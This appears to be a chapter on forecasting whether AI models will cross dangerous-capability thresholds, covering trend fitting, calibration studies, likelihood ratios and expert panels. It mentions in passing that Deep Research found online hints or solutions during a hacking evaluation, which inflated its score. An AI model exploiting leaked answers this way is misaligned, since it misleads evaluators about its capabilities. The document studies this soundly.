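Multiplying three factors is manageable, but longer chains tend to give probabilities that are too low. Six factors of 80% each multiply to 26%. If the forecaster was slightly too cautious each time and the right figure was 90%, the result should have been 53%, so a ten-point error in each factor cuts the answer to about half of what it should be. Treating linked steps as independent makes this worse. If a model has surprised everyone by succeeding at the first three steps, it is probably stronger than they thought, and the estimate of its chances on the fourth should go up.

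The chain may also describe only one of several ways the event could happen. In June 2025 a forecaster might have reasoned that OpenAI would declare a model High only if it beat its predecessors at troubleshooting virology experiments, it matched the median expert on open questions about laboratory protocols, and OpenAI obtained definitive evidence that it helped novices. Multiplying an invented 50% for each condition gives 12.5%.

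OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows that none of the three happened. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It had the best score so far on the protocol questions but stayed below the median expert's 42%, and OpenAI reported no definitive evidence. The company still treated the model as High because several recent improvements, each of which looked minor, could together move a model past the threshold. Outside testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had also seen progress on one very hard biology test, where ChatGPT agent answered four of ten selected questions and o3 had averaged 1.5.

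A simple check is to estimate the probability of "no" separately, by listing the ways "no" could happen. If the chain gives 12.5% for "yes" and the list adds up to 60% for "no", something is missing from one of them.

### Following a trend

When the outcome is a score, earlier scores contain more information than a count of passes and failures. A forecaster can plot those scores against release dates and extend a straight line through them, but the line eventually passes 100%, and a new test may have only a handful of results to fit.

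Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by predicting in two steps. They first predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then predicted its score on a particular test from its general ability.

For general ability they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. In the first step, Pimpale and colleagues draw a straight line through the ratings of frontier models, meaning those that beat every model released before them:

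rating = c × date + d.

In the second step they fit an S-shaped curve, using all models and not only the leading ones:

score = σ(e × rating + f), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and the e in the exponent is the usual constant, about 2.718.

The data determine c, d, e and f. The curve rises slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Suppose a year's progress adds 1.2 (an invented figure) to the quantity inside σ. A score of 50% becomes 77% after one year and 92% after two, so the same gain in general ability adds 27 points in the first year and 15 in the second.

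Going through ratings is useful because the first step can draw on every rated frontier model, including those that nobody has run on the test in question. It also needs only public information, unlike a forecast based on computing power, which companies no longer disclose for most leading models.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of the method on 38 models and six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each version to all the earlier groups. The version that used release dates and Elo ratings missed frontier models' scores by about 9.5 percentage points (the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight). The version that predicted scores directly from release dates missed by 12.5 points. One other version did better, at 8.2 points, by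 combining a model's results on many benchmarks into a measure of general ability, but those results weren't available for all the leading models.

This is decent support for using two steps rather than one, but weak support for forecasting a year ahead. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and they included few frontier models. The six tests also consisted of questions to answer, while the later forecasts were for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools.

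For those forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with the same simple supporting software. They made one forecast for that set-up and another for the best public set-ups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their set-up and 62% with the best public one. For RE-Bench they used METR's scores, where 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

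| Test | Forecast for January 2026, simple set-up | Forecast, best public set-up | Reported by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82%, on 39 of 40 tasks |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | A score on five of the seven tasks |

Both percentages in the last column are Anthropic's own figures. The 80.9% is for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The fair comparison is with the forecasts for the best set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was about 6 points too high, which is within the usual error in the trial on 38 models. On Cybench, it was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast can't be checked properly against five tasks.

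Pimpale and colleagues gave most of the likely explanation for the Cybench miss in advance. They noted that developers had put far less work into getting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench, which left more room for quick gains. They also warned that progress might be faster than forecast because nearly all their data predated "reasoning" models, which use more computing power to work through each problem. SWE-bench Verified scores may have fallen short for a different reason. The S-curve for that test rises to 100%, but scores will level off below that if some of the problems are faulty.

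Two results are too few to judge the method, but they suggest that even a careful trend forecast made about ten months ahead can easily miss by 10 or 15 points.

### From an expected score to a probability

The probability that a model reaches a threshold depends on both its expected score and how far results tend to land from the forecast, which the standard deviation measures. If the threshold is 60% and the trend points to 50%, the model will probably fall short, but the expected score alone doesn't give the exact chance.

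In an invented example, the expected score is 50%, the bar is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points. If errors follow a normal curve, which is symmetrical and bell-shaped, about 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of the expected score, between 40% and 60%. Half of the remaining 32% lie above 60%, so the chance of crossing the bar is about 16%. In general, the forecaster subtracts the expected score from the bar, divides by the standard deviation and looks up the result in a table of the normal curve.

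With a standard deviation of 20 points, the bar is half a standard deviation away and the chance rises to 31%. If there is also an 80% chance that someone tests the model and publishes the result in time, the two estimates fall to 13% and 25%.

| Standard deviation | Chance of scoring above 60% | Times 0.8 for publication |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2% | 2% |
| 10 points | 16% | 13% |
| 20 points | 31% | 25% |

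Although the expected score is 50% in every row, knowing less makes a crossing more likely because a wider curve moves probability outwards in both directions. The probability that moves down, say from 45% to 25%, doesn't affect the chance of a crossing, because it was already below the bar. Some of the probability that moves up crosses the bar. When the expected score is above the bar, the effect reverses. With an expected score of 70%, the chance of beating 60% falls from 84% to 69% as the standard deviation rises from 10 to 20.

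People often give a dangerous capability too low a probability because they know little about the model. A forecaster who says "I know very little about this model, so I'd put it at 2%" is claiming that the score she expects is very unlikely to be off by even ten points. She can't be that sure if she knows very little, so her probability should be higher.

The standard deviation should come from past forecasting errors, if there are any. The trial on 38 models suggests about 10 points over short periods. The two misses for the end of 2025, of 6 and 16 points, have a root mean square of about 12. Since there are so few cases, a somewhat larger figure of about 15 points seems reasonable for a forecast a year ahead. In the example, this gives a 25% chance of crossing the threshold, before applying the factor for publication.

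The margins of error that developers publish with their scores are a poor substitute. OpenAI explains in the Deep Research card that its intervals reflect chance variation across repeated attempts at the same problems. They don't account for the choice of problems, mistakes in the measurement, or uncertainty about how good the next model will be. On a set of professional-level hacking problems, Deep Research solved 29.6% on a single attempt. The figure fell to 17.7% after OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, so a forecaster extending a trend from the first figure would have started about 12 points too high.

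The normal curve also works poorly near the ends of the scale. With an expected score of 87% and a standard deviation of 10 points, it puts about 10% of the probability on scores above 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by working with the quantity inside the S-curve, which has no upper limit. A score of 87% corresponds to 1.9 on that scale. If the standard deviation on that scale is 0.8 (again invented), scores within one standard deviation of 87% run from 75% to 94%, and the chance of beating a bar of 90% is about 36%.

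## Does listing reasons for and against improve the forecast?

Base rates and trends leave out much of what a forecaster knows. She may have read that outside biologists were impressed by a model, or that its developer has been slow to build safeguards. Facts like these are reasons for or against a "yes", and she has to decide how far each should move her probability.

One procedure is to write down the reasons for and against before giving a probability. Suppose the question is whether a developer's next model will cross its High threshold in biology by the end of the year. The forecaster lists everything that favours "yes" and everything that favours "no", including hunches and half-remembered facts. She notes how sure she is of each reason, rates its strength, say from 1 to 7, and then states her probability. The procedure is meant to correct a habit of settling on an answer early and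 then thinking mostly of what supports it.

### The original experiments

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested the procedure on general-knowledge questions with two answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Earlier research had found that people are usually overconfident on such questions. They were right only about 75% of the time when they gave an answer a 90% probability, and about 80% of the time when they claimed to be certain.

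The first experiment had 73 paid volunteers, recruited through an advertisement in a student newspaper. For each of the first ten questions, they chose one of two answers and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For ten more questions of similar difficulty, they first filled in a table with a column for each answer and rows for reasons for and against it. They rated each reason from 1 to 7, then chose an answer and gave a probability. This took about three minutes a question.

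Five volunteers skipped probabilities or misused the scale, which left 68. Without the table, they gave an average probability of 72.0% and got 62.9% of the answers right, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the table, their overconfidence fell to 2.8 points. Their Brier score also fell, from 0.246 to 0.209. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over all questions, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the volunteers did only slightly better than that before they wrote reasons.

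The second experiment tested which kind of reason produced the effect. Another 200 volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way and 30 under a new instruction, which was to choose an answer, write down one or two reasons, and then give a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting each answer, another wrote the best reason contradicting it, and the third wrote one of each.

The table below gives the results of both experiments, first without reasons and then with them. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the probability people stated and the share of answers at that probability that were right. Its square root is roughly the typical gap, so a fall in the score from 0.022 to 0.005 means the typical gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 7.

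| Reasons written | Answers right | Average probability | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

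Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. This also counts against the idea that the volunteers improved in the first experiment only because they worked harder. The contradicting reason improved calibration by a statistically significant amount. It was also the hardest to write: 11 of the 66 people in that group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons instead, and Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. (The improvement remained significant with them included.)

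"One of each" should have worked too, since it included a contradicting reason, and Koriat and colleagues say they do not fully understand why it didn't. They found that the contradicting reasons in this group seldom stood on their own. Many only qualified the supporting reason or cast doubt on it. They suggest that writing even one supporting reason commits a person to her answer, unless she then has to search for every reason against it, as in the first experiment. To check whether the order mattered, they had 44 more people write a reason for each answer before choosing, but that didn't help either.

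These results are weaker than their reputation suggests. Only one of the twelve comparisons in the second experiment was significant, the effect of the contradicting reason on calibration, though Koriat and colleagues had predicted it. The calibration score also fell by the same amount, 0.006, in the "contradicting" and "one of each" groups, so the experiment is weak evidence that one instruction works and the other fails. In the first experiment, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, but about four of those points came from people getting more answers right. That rise was not significant by itself and could have been luck.

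Koriat and colleagues also compared the strength ratings from the first experiment with the probabilities people then stated. The strength of the first reason for the chosen answer correlated with confidence at 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation was about zero for reasons against the chosen answer and for reasons favouring the other one. Having to look for objections seems to have lowered confidence overall, but people who wrote down a strong objection were no less confident than people who wrote down a weak one.

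### Does it work outside that laboratory?

Two later studies had difficulty repeating the first result, according to *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007). One of them was *Subjective confidence in forecasts* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1982). Two of the original researchers also had doubts about such methods. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) says that few remedies for overconfidence had worked and that the successful ones seemed "directive in character". People may take a request for objections as a hint that their numbers are too high, and lower them without learning anything about how much they know.

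In the best test on real events, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (*Insightful or Wishful*, 2010) asked 481 American lawyers to pick a case due for trial within a year, name the minimum result they would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving it. Before giving that probability, 212 of the lawyers had to say why they might fail, while the other 269 did not have to.

The average probability was 64.3% in both groups. Overall, the lawyers reached their goals in about 57% of cases, and the confident ones were too confident whether or not they had listed reasons. The groups differed only among lawyers who rated their chances below 45%, where those who had listed reasons were well calibrated and the others were too pessimistic. Since the researchers had expected listing reasons to curb optimism, this difference looks more like chance than a benefit of the method.

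There are several possible explanations. Many of the lawyers gave only one reason, and 18 of those asked refused to give any. A trial lawyer also thinks about how she might lose as part of her job, so the question may not have brought up anything new. And lawyers want to win. In this respect they resemble a developer's staff forecasting their own model's results more closely than the student volunteers do. (They also resemble them in needing written resolution rules: when interviewers asked afterwards, 66% of the lawyers claimed to have reached their goal.)

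Sieck and colleagues reduced overconfidence in a different way. They think people pick the more familiar answer and then look only for an explanation of why it is true, so in two experiments they had people judge each answer as if it were the only one and give a probability from 0 to 100% that it was true. A forecaster can do the same by judging how likely the model is to cross the threshold and then, separately, how likely it is to stay below it. Suppose she gives 50% to the first and 75% to the second, which add up to 125%. Dividing each by that total gives 40% and 60%, but it would be better to find out which of her two explanations she believed too easily.

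Another version is to imagine that the forecast turned out wrong and explain why. Koriat and colleagues mention related work on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it had been obvious all along. In that work, telling people to try harder or warning them about the bias did not reduce it, but having them write a short explanation of how something that didn't happen could have happened reduced it a great deal. For an evaluation, a forecaster who gave the model a 10% chance of crossing the threshold would write a few lines, dated the day after the deadline, explaining why it had crossed.

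### Listing what is missing

A forecaster may also be overconfident because she overlooks what she doesn't know. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues compared two instructions for answering general-knowledge questions: to give reasons why another answer might be right, or to list missing facts that would help settle the question.

In an experiment with 254 people and four possible answers to each question, those given no instruction were overconfident by 23.5 points. Asking people to consider other answers reduced this to 17.2 points, and asking them to consider missing facts reduced it to 15.5. People who considered other answers were as confident as those given no instruction but got more answers right, 44.2% compared with 37.6%, probably because some of them changed their minds. People who considered missing facts mostly became less confident.

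A further experiment gave 250 people two-answer questions drawn at random from a very large set. Listing missing facts cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Considering the other answer cut it only from 4.5 to 3.4, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two methods could also be due to chance.

This experiment also partly addresses the worry about hints. If people had merely taken the instruction as a hint to lower their numbers, they should have lowered them on every topic. Listing missing facts cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on topics where people were overconfident, such as the calories in food, but made little difference where they had been well calibrated or underconfident. The difference between the two kinds of topic narrowly missed statistical significance, so this evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

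For an evaluation, the list of missing facts might include what tools the testers will give the model, whether the developer will test it again after further training, and how the safety committee treats borderline results. Walters and colleagues note that the instruction helps only people who know enough to recognise what is missing. For example, someone who has never heard of precautionary findings won't list whether the developer will make one.

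Forecasters also need to adapt it. On a trivia question with two answers, a person who knows nothing should say 50%, so lower confidence means moving towards 50%. But a forecaster with a sound base rate of 10% should move back towards 10% when she realises how little she knows about the particular model, because moving towards 50% out of uncertainty would ignore the base rate.

### Spelling out every possible score

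A forecaster can also give a probability to every possible result. For a test score, she divides the scale into ranges such as 0–10% and 11–20% and spreads 100 points of probability over them. This makes her consider results she would otherwise ignore, and earlier research suggested that it reduces overconfidence.

Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, expected to confirm that spreading probability over all the possible outcomes reduces overconfidence, but mostly found the opposite. They ran ten studies, with the analyses fixed in advance, on upcoming American football and basketball games and on other people's preferences. In one, 583 football fans predicted how many points a team would score and gave the probability that their guess was within five points. The average probability was 60.5%, but only 37.7% of the guesses were that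 close. Fans who also spread probability over all the possible scores were about four percentage points more confident than fans who did not, and the increase was about five percentage points in two later basketball studies. The effect was small, and two of the ten studies found none, but the exercise did not significantly reduce confidence in any study.

In another study, it made no difference whether people filled in the ranges before or after guessing. Asking for a second and third guess didn't help either, and tended to raise confidence in the first. Ticking the possible ranges without giving them probabilities barely changed confidence. Hu and Simmons conclude that the harm comes from assigning the probabilities. People give most ranges very little, see that their favourite range has a large share, and feel that their guess was right.

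Hu and Simmons measured people's confidence in a single best guess. Their studies don't directly test forecasts made by adding up the probabilities given to scores above the threshold, but they do give a reason to distrust small probabilities. When people first ticked the ranges they thought possible and then spread probability over all the ranges, more than 60% gave some probability to ranges they had left unticked. A forecaster may therefore enter 3% for "above the threshold" only because the form had a box for it.

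### How much do trivia questions resemble forecasts?

Writing reasons can improve a trivia answer by helping the person recall a half-forgotten fact, which may be why the volunteers in the first experiment got more answers right. A forecaster can look up evidence she neglected, but she can't recall the score of a model that doesn't exist yet, and some of the information she needs isn't available anywhere.

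Trivia experiments may also exaggerate the overconfidence that listing reasons is meant to correct. If researchers choose tricky questions, sensible people will look overconfident. Random error can have the same effect. Suppose people accurately sense how likely they are to be right, but the numbers they write down vary randomly around that likelihood. The highest numbers will tend to be those that random error raised, so on average they will be too high. Sieck and colleagues describe both explanations and hold that neither rules out a real bias.

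Forecasting court cases and football games is more like forecasting evaluations because the results lie in the future, and the evidence from them is less favourable to these methods. Listing reasons did not improve most of the lawyers' forecasts, and spelling out the possibilities made the football fans more confident. None of these experiments involved AI evaluations or people who had days to study a question.

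A forecaster should still look for reasons against her first answer, because it takes a few minutes and the mistake it guards against is plausible. She should look for several independent reasons, since a single objection often only qualifies the reason in favour. But she shouldn't expect the typical seven-point gap from the first experiment, or feel surer of her number because she made a list.

### Turning the list into odds

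The volunteers' objections had little to do with the probabilities they gave. Arithmetic can force each objection to count. For each reason, the forecaster asks how much more likely she would be to see this evidence if the answer were going to be "yes" than if it were going to be "no". The answer is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if yes) / P(evidence, if no).

Suppose a model's early version has done well on a virology test. If 60% of models that go on to cross the threshold do that well, and 20% of those that stay below it do, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 favours "yes", a ratio below 1 favours "no", and a ratio of 1 means that the evidence is irrelevant. The forecaster multiplies her starting odds by each ratio in turn:

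new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

To turn odds back into a probability, she divides them by one plus the odds. In this invented example, she starts from a base rate of 20%, which is odds of 0.25:

| Reason | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| An early version did well on a virology test | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Outside biologists call the model unusually good | 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
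| The developer has announced no new safeguards | 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |

The final forecast is 43%. The order of the reasons makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.5 cancels a ratio of 2. Ratings from 1 to 7 don't work this way because a reason rated 6 isn't necessarily twice as strong as one rated 3, so the forecaster has to estimate the ratios directly.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one is estimated given the reasons before it. Suppose the biologists formed their opinion by reading the virology results. Their praise adds no evidence, because they would have praised any model with that score, whether or not it was going to cross the threshold. The second ratio should therefore be 1 instead of 2, which makes the odds 0.25 × 3 × 0.5, or 0.375, and lowers the forecast from 43% to 27%. A developer whose break-even probability is 35% would start building safeguards at 43% and wait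 at 27%, so counting the same evidence twice would change its decision.

The overlap is often only partial. If the biologists had read the results but also tried the model on a few problems of their own, the second ratio might be 1.4, which gives 34%. The right ratio depends on how much someone who already knew the score would learn from their praise.

The starting number can cause double counting too. If the 20% came from extending a trend in virology scores, a good score that continues the trend is already reflected in the 20%. Only the part of the score that the trend didn't predict should move the forecast. The same applies to "models are improving quickly" if the base rate comes from the newest models.

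Long lists carry a related risk of counting the same evidence more than once. Ten weak reasons for "yes", each with a ratio of 1.3, have a combined ratio of almost 14, which would raise a forecast of 20% to 78%. That increase could be justified if the reasons were independent pieces of evidence, but not if they were all remarks about the same press release. Grouping the reasons by source and giving each group one ratio helps avoid this.

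The ratios are guesses. If all three in the example were too low by a factor of 1.5, the correct forecast would be 72%, and if all three were too high by that factor, it would be 18%. None of the experiments above tested this arithmetic, so they don't show that it makes forecasts more accurate. Its main advantages are that someone else can see which ratio she disagrees with, and that the forecaster can't list a strong objection without changing the forecast.

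### What survey respondents wrote

A few dozen respondents to the AI 2025 survey explained their forecasts. Epoch AI's write-up describes their reasons, several of which would have looked weaker if respondents had been required to assign ratios to them.

On Cybench, the set of hacking tasks where the typical forecast was 20 points too low, some respondents argued that the tasks were hard. They were, but the starting score of 35% already reflected that. A benchmark is about as likely to contain hard tasks in a year when scores jump as in a year when they stall, so the likelihood ratio should have been close to 1. Epoch AI's author adds that it was unclear how people got from this reason to their numbers. Some had apparently not extended the existing trend, which would have given them a starting point to adjust for difficulty if necessary.

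Many also expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, which would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks and bring scrutiny. This reason concerns what developers will report rather than what models can do, so it belongs in the estimate of whether a result appears in time. For Cybench, that depended on the best score that anyone reported. Suppose four developers have models that would score above 80%, and each has a 50% chance of withholding its score (invented figures). If they decide independently, the chance that all four withhold is only about 6%. They face similar pressures, so the true chance would be higher, but still well below 50%. Epoch AI thinks respondents overrated this reluctance, and Anthropic eventually published a score of 82%.

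The argument about reluctance to report is stronger for OpenAI's risk levels, because only OpenAI could report those. But as Epoch AI points out, it would apply equally to all the risk areas, and respondents expected OpenAI to raise its cybersecurity and autonomy levels. It therefore can't explain why they were so much more doubtful that OpenAI would raise its biology level.

Under the 2023 definition, a model could reach High either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a CBRN threat. Many argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly novel biological threat, and Epoch AI's author thinks they were right, but that argument concerns only the first route. As an invented example, if a forecaster gives the expert route a 10% chance and the novice route 30%, and treats the two as independent, the chance of at least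 one is 37%. Even if the novelty argument ruled out the expert route completely, the forecast would fall only to 30%.

Respondents also doubted that models would help novices much, which is close to restating the answer "no". To give this reason a ratio, a forecaster would have to name the observation behind her doubt, such as a trial in which novices with a model did no better than novices without one.

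A reason can also rest on a mistake about the test. Some people who made low forecasts for OSWorld, the test of everyday computer tasks, argued that it needed skill with images, which language models tended to lack. A model could do much of the test without using the graphical display, though Epoch AI says few people probably knew this at the time. Looking at a sample of the tasks would have been more useful than listing another reason.

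The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, were too high instead. Respondents argued that its problems suited reasoning models, that developers were working hard to raise their scores, and that scores tend to climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI's author considers these arguments broadly right and is puzzled by the error. Double counting may partly explain it, because many respondents started from a score of 71.7%, and reasoning models and developers' efforts had already contributed to the jump to that score. The written reasons don't show whether anyone counted these factors again, and chance could explain a miss of about seven points.

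For biology, looking for reasons for the opposite outcome might have helped most with OpenAI's incentives. Respondents asked why the company might hide a High model, but Epoch AI's account mentions nobody who asked why it might announce one without proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 40% chance of having the capability. If OpenAI would announce High for 90% of models that have it and none that lack it, the forecast is 36%. If reluctance to announce cuts the 90% to 60%, the forecast falls to 24%. If OpenAI would also announce High as a precaution for 30% of models that lack the capability, the forecast rises to 42%, above the original 36%. Precaution is easier to think of as a reason now that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acted on it.

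## How are several people's judgements collected and combined?

People who forecast the same evaluation usually know different things about it. One may have tried an early version of the model, another may know how the safety committee treats borderline scores, and a third may have misread the question. An organiser who wants a single probability has to decide when the forecasters may see each other's numbers and which formula to use to combine them.

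### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

Delphi is a family of methods in which the members of a panel give estimates separately, learn what the others estimated and then revise their own. The IDEA protocol is a newer version of it. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate, and a panel works through these steps:

1. Each member studies the question and privately gives an estimate, with reasons.
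2. The members see everyone's estimates and reasons, usually without names, and discuss them with a facilitator.
3. Each member privately gives a second estimate, which can be the same as the first.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates with a formula.

The members use the discussion to share evidence and check whether they all read the question the same way, but they don't have to agree. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, ran the procedure by email with 76 people who had varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef. For one question, participants estimated the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish that surveyors would count per two-minute tow across a certain reef. One participant answered 60, then changed it to 0.6 after seeing the rest of the group's answers. The actual average was 0.14.

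### Low, high, best guess, confidence

For a quantity such as a test score, IDEA asks each panellist for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, her best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Older procedures fix the confidence in advance, for example by asking for a range that she is 80% sure contains the true value, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Under IDEA, she chooses the range first and then states how confident she is in it.

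The organiser converts the ranges to the same confidence level so that the panel can compare them. Suppose a panellist expects a score of 60%, gives limits of 50% and 75%, and is 60% confident in them. To get an 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives limits of 47% and 80%. This conversion is rough, so the panellist can correct the result in the second round.

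*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four questions in three studies, each with between 21 and 34 experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine animals. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 12 percentage points. This was much less than in earlier studies, but those used different people and questions. Two of the three studies provide better evidence because they compared the four questions directly with the older three-question procedure. The four questions reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing.

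The fourth question makes little sense when the estimate is the probability of a one-off event, because no result can show whether a range for that probability was right. Organisers can ask for only the two limits and the best guess, but the evidence above doesn't cover that version. Alternatively, the panel can forecast the score and work out the probability from it. On a normal curve, an 80% range is about 2.6 standard deviations wide, so the range of 47–80% implies a standard deviation of about 13 points. With a best guess of 60%, the chance of scoring above a threshold of 70% is then about 22%.

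### What a Cybench score would mean for an attacker

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of experts who used a shortened version of IDEA to estimate how much a model that could do certain tasks would help a criminal. They did not forecast how well a model would do on Cybench, the set of hacking-competition tasks.

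In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted emails to get into a large company's systems, installs malware, and steals data or money. The experts considered only the malware step, assuming that the emails had worked and that the group had full access to the model. They received a starting figure from professional forecasters, who had put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest the model could solve. The organisers ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them.

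The organisers invited 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and governments to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted and seven completed it, but the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read it and estimate a single probability, without a range, then five minutes to discuss it in two separate groups and two and a half to revise their estimates.

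The table gives their estimates before and after discussion. The first two rows include estimates from two people who left halfway through, and the other rows are based on five people.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Average estimate | Lowest and highest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 35% → 28% | 25–75% → 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 36% → 36% | 25–55% → 27–45% |
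| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 36% → 35% | 30–50% → 30–45% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 44% → 48% | 32–60% → 33–60% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 57% → 58% | 37–75% → 38–75% |

Discussion removed most of the spread on the easiest task, mainly because one person lowered their forecast from 75% to 30%. On the hardest task it removed almost none. The three remaining members of Group A finished at 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two remaining members of Group B both finished at 38%. The average of these forecasts was 58%, which was not close to any of them.

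Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware work involves many connected problems. They also thought few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be over which measurements matter in the real world, in which case more hacking competitions won't reduce it. Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve nearly everything in Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

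They acknowledge that the panel was small and had little time, and that some experts felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The experts also wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or reliably. Without answers, they made different assumptions.

To use these numbers in a forecast, someone also has to estimate the probability that a model reaches each level, which the panel did not do. Suppose, for illustration, that next year's best model has a 30% chance of being able to solve Frog WAF, and that otherwise its limit is Unbreakable. With the panel's estimates of 58% and 35%, the criminals' chance of success is then 0.30 × 58% + 0.70 × 35%, or about 42%. An overall Cybench score may not show which of the panel's estimates applies. The 82% that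 Anthropic reported in 2025 left seven tasks unsolved, and only four tasks in the set took human teams longer than Frog WAF, so Frog WAF may or may not be among the seven.

### A slower version

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a fuller procedure that addresses several of these complaints. "Can solve" now means the model succeeds on the task more than nine times out of ten, can also do easier tasks, and mostly fails at harder ones. Experts answer all four IDEA questions. They complete the two rounds in their own time, which can take up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. They also receive background statistics and practise calibration, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion.

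The researchers also tested whether an expert would simply accept the figures he was given. They had a cybersecurity specialist review twelve probabilities for attacks without AI, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. One reviewer is not much evidence, but other organisers could easily copy the test.

Their way of combining estimates suits a scenario with many steps. A computer simulation picks one expert at random, with an equal chance for each, draws a value for every step from that expert's ranges, and calculates the result. It repeats this many times. Keeping each expert's numbers together changes the result. In an invented example, an attack has two steps that must both succeed. One expert gives each step 20% and the other gives each 80%. Their probabilities for the whole attack are therefore 4% and 64%, which average 34%. Averaging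 the experts at each step first would give 50% for each step and only 25% for the attack. That figure is too low because it ignores that an expert who rates attackers highly at one step tends to do so at the next.

### Does discussion add information or pressure?

In a study of estimates about the Great Barrier Reef, 58 people in eight groups gave estimates before and after discussion. Across the groups, the median share of 80% ranges that contained the true value rose from 69% to 77% after discussion. When people changed a best guess, they typically improved it about two times out of three.

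In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied questions more like those about evaluations, because each had a yes-or-no answer and concerned a one-off event. Five groups of five people estimated the probability that each of 25 findings in social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. After discussion, 254 individual estimates were closer to the truth, 121 were further away and 250 had not changed. The average Brier score fell by 0.03, a modest but useful gain given that participants' first-round scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251.

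Neither study had a comparison group that revised its estimates without discussing them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from considering the question a second time, as Hemming and colleagues acknowledge.

Discussion can also do harm if people move towards the group because they don't want to stand out. Their estimates then become more alike without becoming more accurate, and an outsider may mistake the agreement for evidence. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to score emerging issues, kept the scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. People in the reef study showed little sign of such pressure. They typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses and, if anything, held on to their first answers too firmly.

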